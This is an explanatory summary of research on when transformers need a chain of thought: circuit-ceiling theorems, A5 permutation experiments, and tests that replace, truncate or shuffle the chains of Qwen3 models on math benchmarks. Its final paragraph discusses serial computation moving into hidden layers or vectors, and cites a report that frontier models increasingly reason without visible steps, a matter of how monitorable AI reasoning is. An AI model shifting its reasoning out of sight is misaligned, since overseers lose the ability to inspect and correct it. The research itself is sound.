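He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, used the circuit limits to ask when a transformer can do without its chain of thought. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can reach on random inputs. Such a circuit can simulate one forward pass, and therefore also any fixed number of passes. They derive three results:

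- Suppose that, once the model has finished its chain, somebody replaces it with filler or with anything else that does not depend on what it contained. The model's accuracy then cannot exceed the ceiling, because producing the filler and reading it takes only a fixed number of passes.
- If a model's accuracy is above the ceiling, no fixed number of passes can write close imitations of its chains. For example, if the ceiling is 2% and the model is always right, there must be some set of chains whose probability differs by at least 98 percentage points between the model and the imitator.
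- Once the chain is complete, a single pass can read off the answer, so all the serial work that lifts a model above the ceiling happens in the chain.

None of this depends on how the model was trained, or on whether a person could understand the chain.

The main test case for He and colleagues is the A₅ word problem, which concerns even rearrangements of five objects. It has 60 possible answers, and they put the maximum accuracy at 1/60, the same as random guessing. This limit again assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

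Small transformers that wrote out each intermediate result made no errors on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When He and colleagues erased the intermediate results, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, the same as guessing. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer did not change accuracy without the intermediate results.

The match with the predicted number is weaker evidence than it looks. Erasing the chain also reduced accuracy to guessing when the task was to add numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 60. A single pass can do this task, and models that He and colleagues trained without a chain solved it completely at length 128. Training a model to read its answer from a chain does not push it to learn another method, so its accuracy can collapse after erasure even when the task does not need a chain.

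A further experiment shows that training can fail even on tasks that a transformer can compute in one pass. Models that wrote down only some of the intermediate results, and so had to compute several rearrangements per written step, did no better than guessing. For short gaps, limited expressivity cannot explain this failure, because four-layer models without a chain of thought could track about 30 rearrangements in one pass if training supervised every position.

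He and colleagues also gave open-weight Qwen3 models the A₅ problem in words. With its full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 62% of the time on four rotations and 29% on eight. When filler replaced the chain, no model exceeded 3% at any length. Four rotations are far too few for circuit theory to rule out a one-pass solution, so this failure too reflects what the models had learned.

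On mathematics benchmarks, the highest accuracy a model can reach in one pass is unknown. Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the accuracy of four open-weight models by 52 to 60 percentage points on a set of 500 competition problems, to between 13% and 33%. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. He and colleagues take the remaining accuracy to be the share of the benchmark that needs no serial computation. Under the theorem, it is strictly only a lower bound on the one-pass maximum, since a better-trained model might solve more problems in one pass.

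Partial chains show where the answer comes from. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of Qwen3-32B's chains on the 2024 AIME problems, its accuracy closely followed the share of chains that already stated the answer:

| Share of the chain kept | Answer already stated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the whole chain, even though the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. He and colleagues attribute this to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order. But shuffling also removes the wording that marks one number as the answer, and the models had probably never seen such text, so the result is poor evidence about depth.

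The theorems require the number of serial steps to grow with the input, but the steps need not be readable. They can also come from looped layers or from hidden vectors fed back into the model. On inputs of a fixed size, extra layers can replace written steps. In the A₅ experiments, models without a chain of thought tracked about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.
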